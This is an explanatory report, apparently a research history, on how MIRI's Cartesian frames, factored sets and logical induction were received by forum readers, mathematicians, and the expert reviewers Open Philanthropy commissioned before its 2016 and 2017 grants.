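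Publication on a forum brought some informal checking. One reader found a mistake in the example of the agent that picks the world by itself. According to the post, this agent can prevent only facts that are true in at most one world, but it can actually prevent any fact that isn't true in every world. The post still contains the mistake, which doesn't affect its theorems.

Another reader began translating the theory into HOL (higher-order logic), a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The reader needed the collection of all frames to be a set in HOL. But if any set could be a frame's agent, every set of frames would be the agent of some frame, so there would be at least as many frames as sets of frames. This is impossible because, as Georg Cantor proved, any set has more subsets than members. The reader proposed formalizing only frames with finitely many options,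 and Garrabrant replied that little would be lost. A third reader encoded an example in Avalog, an experimental theorem prover, but described the result as very basic.

The preprint *Cartesian Frames* (2021) followed on 22 September 2021. Garrabrant (2021) announced it two days later and credited Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild with rewriting the material for philosophers. The announcement received no comments. The paper's abstract presents the theory as a calculus of the actions open to agents, and suggests that it could shed light on decision theory and formal epistemology. The paper also connects frames with two subjects that philosophers already discuss: group agency and "small worlds", the simplified descriptions of the world people use when making a decision.

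No journal or conference appears to have published the paper. Its arXiv record has a single version and no journal reference. arXiv lists it under category theory, where few of its intended readers would come across it.

Having philosophers as co-authors doesn't seem to have led others in their field to take up Garrabrant's other work. Lopez-Wild also co-wrote *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, which doesn't cite logical induction even though its subject is closely related. Lopez-Wild had written a paper with Garrabrant and presumably knew about logical induction, so lack of awareness probably doesn't explain the missing citation.

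### One paper and a dozen posts

Searches in December 2026 found one outside paper that builds on Cartesian frames, Marks (2024), *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*. It starts from the idea that a language model is a simulator that can play many characters. A Cartesian frame is a table with room for only one agent and its environment, so Marks gives each agent its own dimension. With two agents and an environment, the table becomes a three-dimensional block.

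Marks acknowledges that Garrabrant's theory can already describe several agents by combining frames, but the block is easier to build into a model of a simulator. That model drops the environment and treats everything in the simulation as a character. The paper concludes that inspecting the characters' design cannot prove that one is aligned with another. It uses Cartesian frames mostly for vocabulary, and its argument relies on the Löbian obstacle, an older MIRI problem about why a formal system can't fully trust another system as strong as itself.

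*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by David Abel and colleagues, starts from a similar idea to Cartesian frames. It argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a "reference frame", a set of commitments that an observer has to make, including where to draw the boundary around the system. The paper points out that in reinforcement learning, moving this boundary can change which behaviour is best. It leaves a precise mathematical definition of reference frames to future research. A Cartesian frame could supply part of that definition because it makes the boundary explicit, but it doesn't represent an agent's goals. The paper is better evidence that other researchers care about Garrabrant's question than that they have adopted Cartesian frames.

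Most of the response has been on the forums. The page for *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* lists 39 posts that link to it, the latest from November 2025. Twelve are part of the sequence. Going by their titles, another fourteen or so are Garrabrant's later work, announcements, surveys of the field and posts about an annual review of the site's best writing. That leaves about a dozen posts in five years that may use or develop the idea, well short of the community Garrabrant hoped for. The list would miss work that used frames without linking to the first post.

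The most prominent of these posts belong to Andrew Critch's 2022 series on boundaries, which are what separate a living thing, a person or an institution from its surroundings. But Critch, who worked with Garrabrant on logical induction, defines boundaries with directed Markov blankets instead of frames. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that carries all the influence between the inside of a system and the outside, so anyone who knows their values learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. Another post, *Cartesian frames as generalised models* (2021), translates frames into a different framework for how agents picture the world.

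Readers who commented on the theory mostly liked it. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, gave the first post the highest possible vote in the review of 2020's posts because "it captures something that seems philosophically important to me". Pace took from the post the idea that people have more agency when they treat fewer facts as fixed, but admitted that he didn't follow the mathematics on the first few readings. A reader who summarized the sequence for a newsletter on alignment research praised its account of observation but left out the general definition of a subagent as too unintuitive. That reader also warned against expecting the theory to help find agents inside a neural network.

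Interest fell quickly after the introduction. The first post has a score of 157, based on readers' votes, while the eleven later posts, which contain most of the new mathematics, have scores between 20 and 62.

One commenter raised a more serious difficulty. If every combination of the agent's and the environment's choices led to a different world, a frame would only record those choices, so interesting frames need different combinations to lead to the same world. But the basic laws of physics, as usually understood, never merge two different states into one, so the worlds in a frame must be simplified descriptions. The commenter asked why many different agents should share the same set of worlds if it has been simplified to suit one of them. Garrabrant's theory includes a way to move from detailed worlds to coarser ones, which may change what an agent can observe, but it doesn't determine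 which level of detail is right.

The December searches found no paper by a category theorist or decision theorist that responds to Cartesian frames, apart from the one Herrmann and Lopez-Wild wrote with Garrabrant.

### Factored sets

By the time the preprint came out, Garrabrant had moved on to finite factored sets, which are meant to explain time and causation. Garrabrant introduced them on 23 May 2021, six months after the last post on Cartesian frames. In the interview with AXRP, Garrabrant said that logical induction took time for granted, and added, "I don't know what time is yet."

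The usual tool for this is the causal graph, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows run from causes to effects and may never form a loop. Agents who plan ahead seem to create loops. A Go player's prediction of the game affects the next move, which affects how the game goes, which is what the player was predicting. Garrabrant suggests that the prediction and the game are the same thing described at two levels of detail, and that the rougher description comes first. This is difficult for Pearl's method of inferring causes from data, which has trouble when one variable completely determines another.

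A factored set replaces the graph with a way of breaking a set of possibilities into independent questions. For example, asking for the value of any one bit divides the 32 strings of five bits into two groups. The five questions, one for each bit, are a factorization because every combination of answers picks out exactly one string.

The history of any other question is the smallest group of factors that settles its answer. One question comes no later than another if its history is contained in the other's. "What is the first bit?" therefore comes before "Do the first two bits match?", which depends on two factors. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, extends orthogonality to cases where the answer to a third question is already known. The main theorem is that two questions are orthogonal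 given a third exactly when they are statistically independent given the third under every probability distribution that fits the factored set.

Garrabrant hoped to carry much of the theory of Cartesian frames over to factored sets. In the factored-set version, a member is a subagent of a team if learning the member's choice gives no further information about the world once the team's action is known. This fits a committee whose internal arguments affect the outside world only through its decisions. Unlike the original definition, this one is symmetric, so the member and the world could swap places in it. Garrabrant told AXRP that the translation might have lost something, and that factored sets had made it harder to see how to define an agent.

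The introductory posts on frames and on factored sets each scored 157 points, but research on factored sets has continued for longer. The 2021 preprint closely followed Garrabrant's forum posts. *Factored space models* (2024), which came out after Garrabrant had left MIRI, has six authors, including the computer scientist Holger Dell. It presents the theory to causality researchers as an alternative to causal graphs. In one of its motivating examples, the given variables are the pixels of an image, but the causes of interest are the positions of objects, which have to be computed from the pixels. The paper's central theorem generalizes d-separation, the standard rule for reading independence off a causal graph.

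Factored sets haven't been published in an archival venue either, as far as the available records show. The IT University of Copenhagen still listed *Factored space models* as a preprint in April 2026. Other researchers have started to cite the paper. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), a preprint on when a group counts as a single agent, cites it alongside research on causal influence diagrams, a rival way to model agents.

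## How did mathematicians and logicians respond?

Garrabrant and colleagues posted their preprint on logical induction on 12 September 2016. Within a week, two mathematics blogs had discussed it: the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics, physics and philosophy, and Shtetl-Optimized, the blog of the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson.

Qiaochu Yuan (2016) introduced the paper to the Café's readers on 19 September in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. Yuan pointed out that mathematicians already reason with informal probabilities. For example, the chance that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For numbers of the form 2^(2^n) + 1, this chance roughly halves each time n goes up by one, so the chances for all the larger ones add up to very little. Kent Boklan and John Conway used probabilistic arguments to support the conjecture that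 mathematicians have already found every prime of this form. Yuan speculated that logical induction might clarify such arguments, and hoped the ideas would "get more attention from the mathematical community".

The post drew 25 comments. One reader complained that Yuan had stopped "just before the fun bit", and another briefly explained the trading firm and the fixed-point argument, which the post had left out. No commenter disputed a theorem or reported checking one. Mike Shulman, a category theorist who asked some of the sharpest questions, admitted he had read nothing about how the algorithm works. Commenters disagreed mainly about what a theory of mathematical belief should explain.

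### Corfield's objection

David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, had already written a book chapter on degrees of belief in mathematics. It built on the work of George Pólya, who studied how mathematicians judge a conjecture before anyone proves it. Corfield considered analogy the most important of Pólya's patterns of reasoning. If A resembles B, and A turns out to be true, B becomes more likely, because the two may share common ground that nobody has yet described.

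One of Pólya's examples is Leonhard Euler's calculation of the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. A polynomial factors into a product with one term for each of its roots. Euler treated (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial with infinitely many roots, at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on:

(sin x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying this out gives an x² term with the coefficient −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π². The x² coefficient in the usual series for (sin x)/x is −1/6, so the sum should be π²/6. In Euler's time, no theorem justified the step from polynomials to (sin x)/x. Karl Weierstrass proved one much later.

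Corfield also quoted the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes. According to Morgan, experts did not agree on whether it was true until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture. They then came to believe both conjectures because of evidence for the broader one, although Thurston's work had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture.

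Corfield objected that logical induction explains little about such cases. The preprint concedes that a logical inductor can't choose to work on a particular question, and Corfield took this to mean that it would explain little about what gives a mathematician "a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture". To Shulman, the concession seemed to mean only that nobody can direct an inductor to look for evidence about a chosen statement, and Shulman asked how that was related to a mathematician's reasons for belief. But Corfield's worry about analogy didn't depend on that passage, and Shulman also asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies.

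Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, answered that it can if the analogy shows up in long lists of statements. Suppose an efficient program can write out two sequences of hard-to-settle sentences, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … about one kind of object and ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, … about another, and that φₙ and ψₙ are usually either both true or both false. The inductor's prices for φₙ and ψₙ will then move together, except where it has learned to predict their differences. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the cheaper one and selling the other.

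Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians care about come as matched lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed and argued more generally that if mathematicians have a mental procedure for making good guesses, an efficient program can presumably carry it out. A trader could then use that program to bet, so the inductor's prices must become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses.

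This reply shows that a logical inductor can eventually match any efficient method of guessing, however creative the method looks. The reply is much weaker for single cases, such as the sum Euler had to find or the conjecture the topologists had to judge. The logical induction criterion allows a trader to make a limited profit by being right about one sentence, so it doesn't require a sensible price for that sentence before someone settles it. The general argument also needs a long series of guesses that proofs eventually confirm or refute.

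Even when the argument works, it doesn't explain why an analogy is evidence. The inductor would give more weight to the trader that spots analogies because that trader had made money, and someone would still have to work out what the trader was doing. Yuan suggested leaving that to cognitive science, since the paper is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think. But Corfield's question about what makes a belief reasonable is also a question about ideal reasoners.

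### Old evidence, pseudo-distributions and bounded rationality

Corfield also gave a worked example of the problem of old evidence, the puzzle of how a theory can gain support from a fact that everyone already knew. In his example, you have derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and you are 50 percent sure it is right. A friend points out that setting the height to zero gives the correct area of a flat ring. You already knew the ring's area, but not that your formula would reproduce it.

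If the formula is right, it is certain to pass this test. Suppose you also think there is a 10 percent chance that it is wrong and passes anyway. The total chance of passing is then 60 percent, and your confidence should rise to

0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 83 percent.

Shulman and Yuan both traced the puzzle to the assumption that a reasoner sees every consequence of a theory at once. Logical induction drops this assumption, although the preprint doesn't settle how well it handles old evidence. Corfield wanted more than that, because a proof that a fact follows from a theory doesn't show how well the theory accounts for it.

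The two best-known mathematicians in the thread, Terence Tao and John Baez, each suggested a related line of research but did not assess the paper itself. Tao mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to model logical uncertainty with "pseudo-distributions", which are assignments of probabilities that only have to look consistent to an observer with limited computing power. Tao added that the idea did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, which takes into account the time and effort that thinking takes, and expected it to matter for AI that does mathematics.

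Soares, another of its authors, asked Baez which directions would be most exciting to pursue. Soares also listed open questions about games between limited reasoners, how a reasoner should choose what to compute, and how to evaluate actions that a program will provably not take. The reading list for the question about games included the grain of truth paper, the thread's only link to reflective oracles. Baez did not reply, and the discussion ended.

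### Aaronson's readers

MIRI (2016) said in its October newsletter that both blogs were discussing the paper. On Aaronson's blog, MIRI probably meant *Shtetl-Optimized Open Thread* (Aaronson, 2016), which began ten days before the preprint came out and where readers could ask one another about anything. One asked what complexity theorists mean when they call an unproved conjecture "probably" true. A reader called Sniffnoy, who according to Aaronson has a doctorate in mathematics, replied that nobody had made sense of such probabilities, though MIRI was working on it.

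Sniffnoy returned on 13 September with news of the preprint. After reading the summary, Sniffnoy thought that MIRI might have found the first sensible notion of logical probability, and added "wow!" The introduction made Sniffnoy less sure, because a logical inductor that checks more and more cases of a general claim doesn't necessarily become certain of it, which looked like a defect. Another reader pointed to Sawin and Demski's 2013 proof that fixing this would mean giving up other good properties. The two then worked through a step in the proof that was confusing because it used a standard term to classify sentences, when the same term can also classify sets of numbers. Sniffnoy concluded that a good theory probably shouldn't have the missing property.

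This conversation was more technical than the one at the Café, but it was about the 2013 proof, and Sniffnoy did not expect to read past the new paper's introduction. Aaronson did not join the exchange or comment on logical induction, though partway through he answered a question about whether Edward Snowden deserved a pardon. He may have discussed the new paper elsewhere on the blog that autumn.

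### How independent was the enthusiasm?

MIRI mentioned both blogs in a fundraising post that October. A commenter named Gregory was wary of the attention, replying that the blogging came from "people already in MIRI's sphere of influence/former staff". Soares answered that, as far as Soares knew, MIRI had never worked with Aaronson, though they were on good terms. Gregory apologized for any overstatement but asked about Yuan. Soares confirmed that Yuan had done an unpaid internship at MIRI in 2013, attended three of its early workshops, and occasionally been paid to tutor its staff.

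The caution was therefore justified for the Café post but, by MIRI's account, not for Aaronson. It also helps in reading the thread, where the praise came from Yuan and the most detailed defence came from the paper's own authors. Corfield, Shulman, Tao and Baez were curious enough to comment, but none endorsed the theory or said they would work on it.

The immediate mathematical follow-up came from people already working on MIRI's problems. The newsletter that mentioned the two blogs also listed four new posts about logical inductors on a forum for agent foundations research. One showed that the set of logical inductors isn't convex, which means averaging the prices of two logical inductors doesn't always produce another logical inductor.

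### Are long-run guarantees enough?

The most sustained criticism came from a blogger named Rob. He objected that the criterion only concerns whether a trader can make unlimited profits, not how quickly the inductor corrects the mistake the trader is exploiting. His criticism appeared on LessWrong as *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, and Kosoy, the mathematician who had extended the method to forecasting, replied at length.

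Rob illustrated this with two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method uses the slope of the curve to improve each guess. The alternative is to test every fraction in an arbitrary order. Both get as close to the answer as anyone likes if they run long enough, but only Newton's method is useful in practice. Rob thought the logical induction criterion could not tell these two kinds of method apart.

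Rob's related argument is harder to dismiss. The algorithm adds one new trader from its list each day. If it stopped adding traders after some enormous number of days, all the theorems in the paper would fail, because they depend on every efficient trader eventually joining. Yet nobody alive would ever see a difference in the prices. Rob concluded that the theorems have little to do with whatever might make the method useful in practice.

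Kosoy replied that a shortened list would still protect the inductor against every trader on it, and that a sensible list would put simple traders first because simple patterns matter more. Slow learning about obscure patterns is unavoidable, since two theories that differ only in their predictions about the distant future can't be told apart until then. Kosoy also cited a classic paper by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins on how people with different beliefs come to agree. That paper has more than 500 citations, though it doesn't cover how quickly they agree either.

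Kosoy's best point was that the proof also gives a stronger result, which limits roughly how much the forecaster can lose to a given gambler before it catches up. The limit is tighter for gamblers near the top of the list. Statisticians often prove guarantees of this kind for ordinary learning methods. But Rob's point about the published criterion stands, since the criterion doesn't specify the order of the list. By the end, both agreed that a good ordering would matter a great deal. Another commenter, Alex, cited the theorem that no program can work out how long to wait for an accurate price, and expected that even a fast approximation of logical induction could never complete enough steps to give accurate probabilities.

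### Did defensive forecasting get there first?

Another objection is about credit. Statisticians had used the central step of the construction more than a decade earlier, in a method called defensive forecasting. A commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that accounts of logical induction should mention this method as a precursor. Kosoy's paper does mention it.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive forecasting*, consider a forecaster who gives probabilities for a series of yes-or-no events while a gambler bets against the forecasts. Before each event, the gambler announces a function S, where S(p) is the number of one-dollar tickets the gambler will buy if the forecast is p. A negative number means selling. The forecaster then chooses p. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the gambler gains

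S(p) × (y − p).

The forecaster looks for a p where S(p) is zero, so that the gambler places no bet. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1, and the gambler pays full price for every ticket. If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0, and the gambler sells tickets for nothing. A continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero, so one of these choices is always available, and the gambler never makes money. For example, a gambler with S(p) = 0.6 − p buys below 60 cents and sells above it, so the forecaster announces 0.6.

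*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) describes a way of turning laws of probability into forecasting procedures. The forecaster imagines a gambler who would grow rich if the forecasts broke a particular law. Because this gambler never profits, the forecasts obey the law.

Logical induction finds its prices in much the same way. It combines the traders into one firm, requires their orders to vary continuously with the price, and looks for prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. Because it prices many sentences at once, it needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead of the simple fact about changes of sign. Vovk also discusses a version in which the gambler's bets may jump and the forecaster randomizes instead. MIRI had used both solutions, randomization in reflective oracles and continuity in logical induction.

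The largest difference is how bets pay out. In defensive forecasting, each event is settled before the next forecast, so everyone knows how much money the gambler has. A logical inductor prices sentences that may not be proved for millions of days, if ever. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore had to define a trader's wealth in every world that is still plausible, and limit the trader's losses in each. The theorems about coherence, undecidable sentences and self-trust depend on this part of the theory, which has no counterpart in the 2005 method.

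The older method has a practical advantage, however. Vovk and colleagues simplified one of their forecasting procedures and tested it empirically, which nobody could do with the full logical induction algorithm. Their paper also appeared straight away in conference proceedings, those of the 2005 workshop on AI and statistics.

Treating prediction as a game is an older idea still. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945 and describes a revival in the 1990s led by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's work on calibration. The objection is therefore right about the pricing step but not about the application to logic. A statistician who knew this literature would have recognized the proof strategy and could reasonably have found it less surprising than MIRI's supporters did.

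### Logicians in print

It is unclear how far logicians have responded in their own journals. The December 2026 searches did not cover the literature on self-referential probability (probabilities for sentences that mention those same probabilities), journal articles on probabilities for sentences of arithmetic, or logicians' responses to reflective oracles. The searches are therefore no basis for saying that such responses are few. The closest thing to one that they found is the Warwick pair's paper on a rival market.

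In 2019, *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a related theorem by Critch, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Löb's theorem is a classic result from 1955 about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if sentence S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

In 2026, the mathematician Lionel Levine of Cornell University was using AI models to prepare open problems for *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to mathematicians to join the field. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions in July 2026, seven years after a respected logic journal published the proof. Other researchers have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The preprint on logical induction has many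 more pages of proofs and hasn't been published in a journal.

### Levine's invitation to mathematicians

Levine, a mathematician outside MIRI, gives logical induction one paragraph in *Math for AI safety*, dated 13 September 2026, ten years after the Café thread. The paragraph is in the section on logic and game theory, after an account of FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

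Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever. If there is a proof of the sentence "both FairBots cooperate", each program will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes the sentence true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the sentence itself.

Levine then brings in logical induction to give such a program a degree of confidence while it is still looking for a proof. Levine describes the criterion accurately and favourably but states no theorem about logical inductors.

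The survey is meant to recruit mathematicians by giving them problems to solve, and none of its eight open problems involves logical induction. The problem at the end of the logic section is to determine how much longer a proof can become when Löb's theorem is applied to proofs of limited length. Levine's discussion of agents that can't compute everything cites economists on bounded rationality, as Baez had suggested in 2016, and then develops a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to make their predictions come true.

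Levine's survey doesn't mention reflective oracles or Cartesian frames in its text or its 80 references. It does cover other work in agent foundations. It explains the FairBot theorem, whose authors include several MIRI researchers, and cites a 2025 manuscript by Sam Eisenstat on how an agent forms concepts. It also cites the original paper on assistance games and includes a theorem and an open problem about causal influence diagrams.

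Levine chose the structure, but an AI model, Claude Opus 4, read about 100 AI safety papers, summarized them and helped write the first draft, so the selection doesn't reflect Levine's judgement alone. A paper missing from that reading list was less likely to be included. The absence of the other two formalisms is therefore evidence that they had low visibility, not that Levine considered and rejected them.

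## What did expert reviewers conclude when a funder asked them?

In 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI, the Open Philanthropy Project commissioned experts to read several of MIRI's papers closely and answer set questions about them. Open Philanthropy was then a joint initiative of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. When it published its decision, it explained that MIRI's work often fits no particular academic field, so few people were clearly qualified to judge it.

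### How the review worked

The review covered five pieces of work from 2015 and 2016:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a conference paper about software that reasons about its own proofs
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Kosoy
- *Inductive Coherence*, a preprint about probabilities for mathematical sentences
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, a preprint about predicting slow computations
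- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of them reviewed each of the four written works. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers. Each written work got two external reviews except the HOL paper, which got one because people with the right background were so hard to find. (These assignments add up to seven reviews, one fewer than the number of reviewers.)

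The external reviewers assessed each paper's novelty and technical quality, and estimated how long a competent researcher would need to get similar results. The advisers also considered whether the work would help make AI safe. Daniel Dewey, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI grants, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

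### What the experts did not read

No external reviewer saw logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI presented the result in person to Dewey and Christiano, whose reviews of it are not public. Open Philanthropy announced its grant on 6 September 2016, six days before Garrabrant and colleagues posted their preprint. On 21 September the paper also appeared in the *Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity*, an online archive of complexity theory reports.

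Reflective oracles got no review. MIRI's own list of its five best results included the grain of truth paper and counted two preprints, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*, as one result. Open Philanthropy counted them as two and left out the grain of truth paper. Soares later said the paper hadn't met other criteria the funder was interested in.

Open Philanthropy described two such criteria. It wanted to favour newer staff, to find out what an additional researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI had written with Christiano, who was by then advising Open Philanthropy. The second criterion rules out the 2015 paper on reflective oracles, which Christiano co-wrote. The criteria explain the omission of the grain of truth paper less well, since Christiano wasn't an author and Taylor, who was, had only recently joined MIRI. Both criteria are about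 who wrote a paper, so the omission isn't evidence about the quality of the mathematics.

### The two precursors of logical induction

Logical induction grew out of an attempt to combine the methods of the two preprints. Each preprint handles one part of logical uncertainty, as MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) explains. *Inductive Coherence* is about logical relationships. If each sentence in an endless series provably implies the next, an inductively coherent predictor's probabilities eventually respect this pattern, even for sentences whose proofs it hasn't found.

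*Asymptotic Convergence* is about statistical patterns, such as the share of a certain kind of program that outputs 1. A predictor can learn these patterns from programs that have finished running, but slow programs may take a very long time to produce their outputs. Such delays can make standard methods fail. Suppose outcomes come in ever longer runs, one coin flip decides every outcome in a run, and nobody sees the outcomes until the run ends. The right forecast for each new run is 50 percent. But after a long run of heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads has an excellent record, because the latest run outweighs all the earlier ones. A method that favors the forecaster with the best record will therefore put the probability of heads close to 100 percent.

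The paper's algorithm, EvOp, avoids this by comparing forecasters only on widely spaced predictions, so a long run counts for little more than a single flip. If one forecaster makes the best possible predictions, EvOp's predictions approach that forecaster's.

### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external reviews and four by advisers.

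The first external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* thought its theorems looked correct but saw no reason to focus on these particular properties. The algorithm's running time was doubly exponential, so it grew faster than 2^n. The reviewer also suspected that no program could work out how close an early probability was to its final value, which would make the early probabilities of little use for decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues soon proved that logical induction has a similar limit, since no program can calculate how long to wait for its probabilities to become accurate. Logical induction does better on the objection about the choice of properties, because its many properties follow from a single criterion.

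The second external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods didn't. The reviewer also pointed to research on proof complexity that the paper hadn't cited.

An adviser who reviewed the same paper doubted that it had much to do with safety. The adviser reasoned that an inductively coherent system could still be certain of something false today, as long as it would eventually correct the mistake, and that a system that missed many patterns could still be safe if it estimated its own uncertainty accurately. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its options are.

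*Asymptotic Convergence* got worse reviews. One external reviewer found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem, though they looked fixable with considerable effort. This reviewer also thought it almost self-defeating to use unlimited computing power to answer a question about reasoners who don't have enough of it. The reviewer estimated that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and might need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The gap between these estimates suggests they were rough, but neither reviewer thought the paper was a major achievement.

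The HOL paper was the exception. It describes a way for a proof system to reason about a copy of itself, which could reason about another copy, and so on. Because such a system can't prove its own consistency, each extra level requires a stronger assumption about how large infinite sets can be. One possible use is software that checks a new version of itself before installing it. The external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but noted that the paper didn't demonstrate any self-updating software.

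One of the advisers called the HOL paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected advanced AI to rely more on rules of thumb than on formal proofs.

### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work, apart from the HOL paper, was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Reviewers were sharply divided on Kosoy's draft. Overall, Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

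Some of MIRI's supporters thought this comparison unfair, because stating a new problem precisely can be harder than proving theorems about it. Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had considered this too. Several had doubted that MIRI's definitions captured the problem it wanted to solve.

The advisers also strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its overall judgment of the agenda's value tentative. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

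Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000 for one year. Its reasons for making the grant included doubt about its own assessment, MIRI's early work on drawing attention to AI risk, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review, so the amount doesn't show how much the funder valued the mathematics.

### Soares's predictions

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had emailed Open Philanthropy his predictions before the reviews began. For each paper, he estimated the chances that an external reviewer would find it good, bad or "meh". He published the email as an appendix to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

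| Work | Predicted chance of "good" | Reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 10% | Very favourable |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Unenthusiastic |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | Unfavourable |
| Grain of truth paper | 40% or more | Not reviewed |

Soares correctly expected little enthusiasm for the two preprints but was too pessimistic about the HOL paper. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. After one reviewer found the gaps in *Asymptotic Convergence*, he admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI updated the preprint with clarifications by Taylor.

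MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would have too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. The predictions can't show whether lack of time explains the reviewers' response, because a director who knew the papers were weak would have predicted the same response as one who knew they were strong but hard to appreciate.

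### Did the value lie in the conflict between the papers?

Soares agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote that neither preprint was particularly compelling on its own, and that MIRI was interested in the relationship between them. Their methods conflicted, he said, and the attempt to reconcile them had led to logical induction.

The reviewers had some chance to see this. One external reviewer quoted MIRI's announcement of the two papers, and the adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought the conflict might be more interesting than the paper. But the review form covered one paper at a time. MIRI (2016) concluded that either it had explained the work badly or the importance of these results was hard to judge from the papers alone.

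Soares also had a good answer to one technical objection. A reviewer had asked why *Asymptotic Convergence* didn't use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares pointed out that the paper's coin-flip example was designed to show this method failing.

His account of how the two preprints led to logical induction is plausible, since the new result soon followed. This makes the preprints more valuable as steps in a research programme, but the reviewers could still be right about what each paper had achieved. Soares told Open Philanthropy's critics and supporters much the same a few weeks later, when he said that the *Asymptotic Convergence* proof had taken less than a week.

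### Lewis's criticism

Gregory Lewis, the commenter who had been wary of the blog posts about logical induction, raised the review in a comment on MIRI's fundraising post that October. He was troubled that experts found so much of MIRI's work unimpressive, even after a funder had gone to such lengths to understand it. He worried less that MIRI might have chosen the wrong problems, because he thought a young field should try many approaches. But he thought the graduate student comparison was harsh, given how Open Philanthropy had selected the papers.

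Lewis asked why MIRI hadn't sent its best papers by academic standards. Soares answered that MIRI had published only ten papers on its research agendas in the relevant 15 months, and that Open Philanthropy had set several conditions. To impress reviewers, he might have replaced the two preprints with the grain of truth paper and Critch's paper on Löb's theorem. Problems were later found in both. The grain of truth paper hadn't fully solved the problem, as its authors discovered, and an AI model found a gap in Critch's paper. Referees had accepted both papers, so Open Philanthropy's reviewers might not have noticed these problems either.

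Soares blamed part of the outcome on poor communication, much of it his own. Partway through the review, Dewey had written a summary of MIRI's views that revealed many misunderstandings. Lewis found this explanation worrying because if MIRI couldn't make its case to Dewey, who had worked with it before and had spent 100 hours on the task, it would struggle to persuade the rest of the field.

Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. The loser would donate the money to a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis lost and called himself "wiser, albeit poorer". Shulman chose MIRI as the charity.

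### The 2017 reversal

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a researcher interested in AI safety whom others in machine learning generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy said it had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. The review made it much more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

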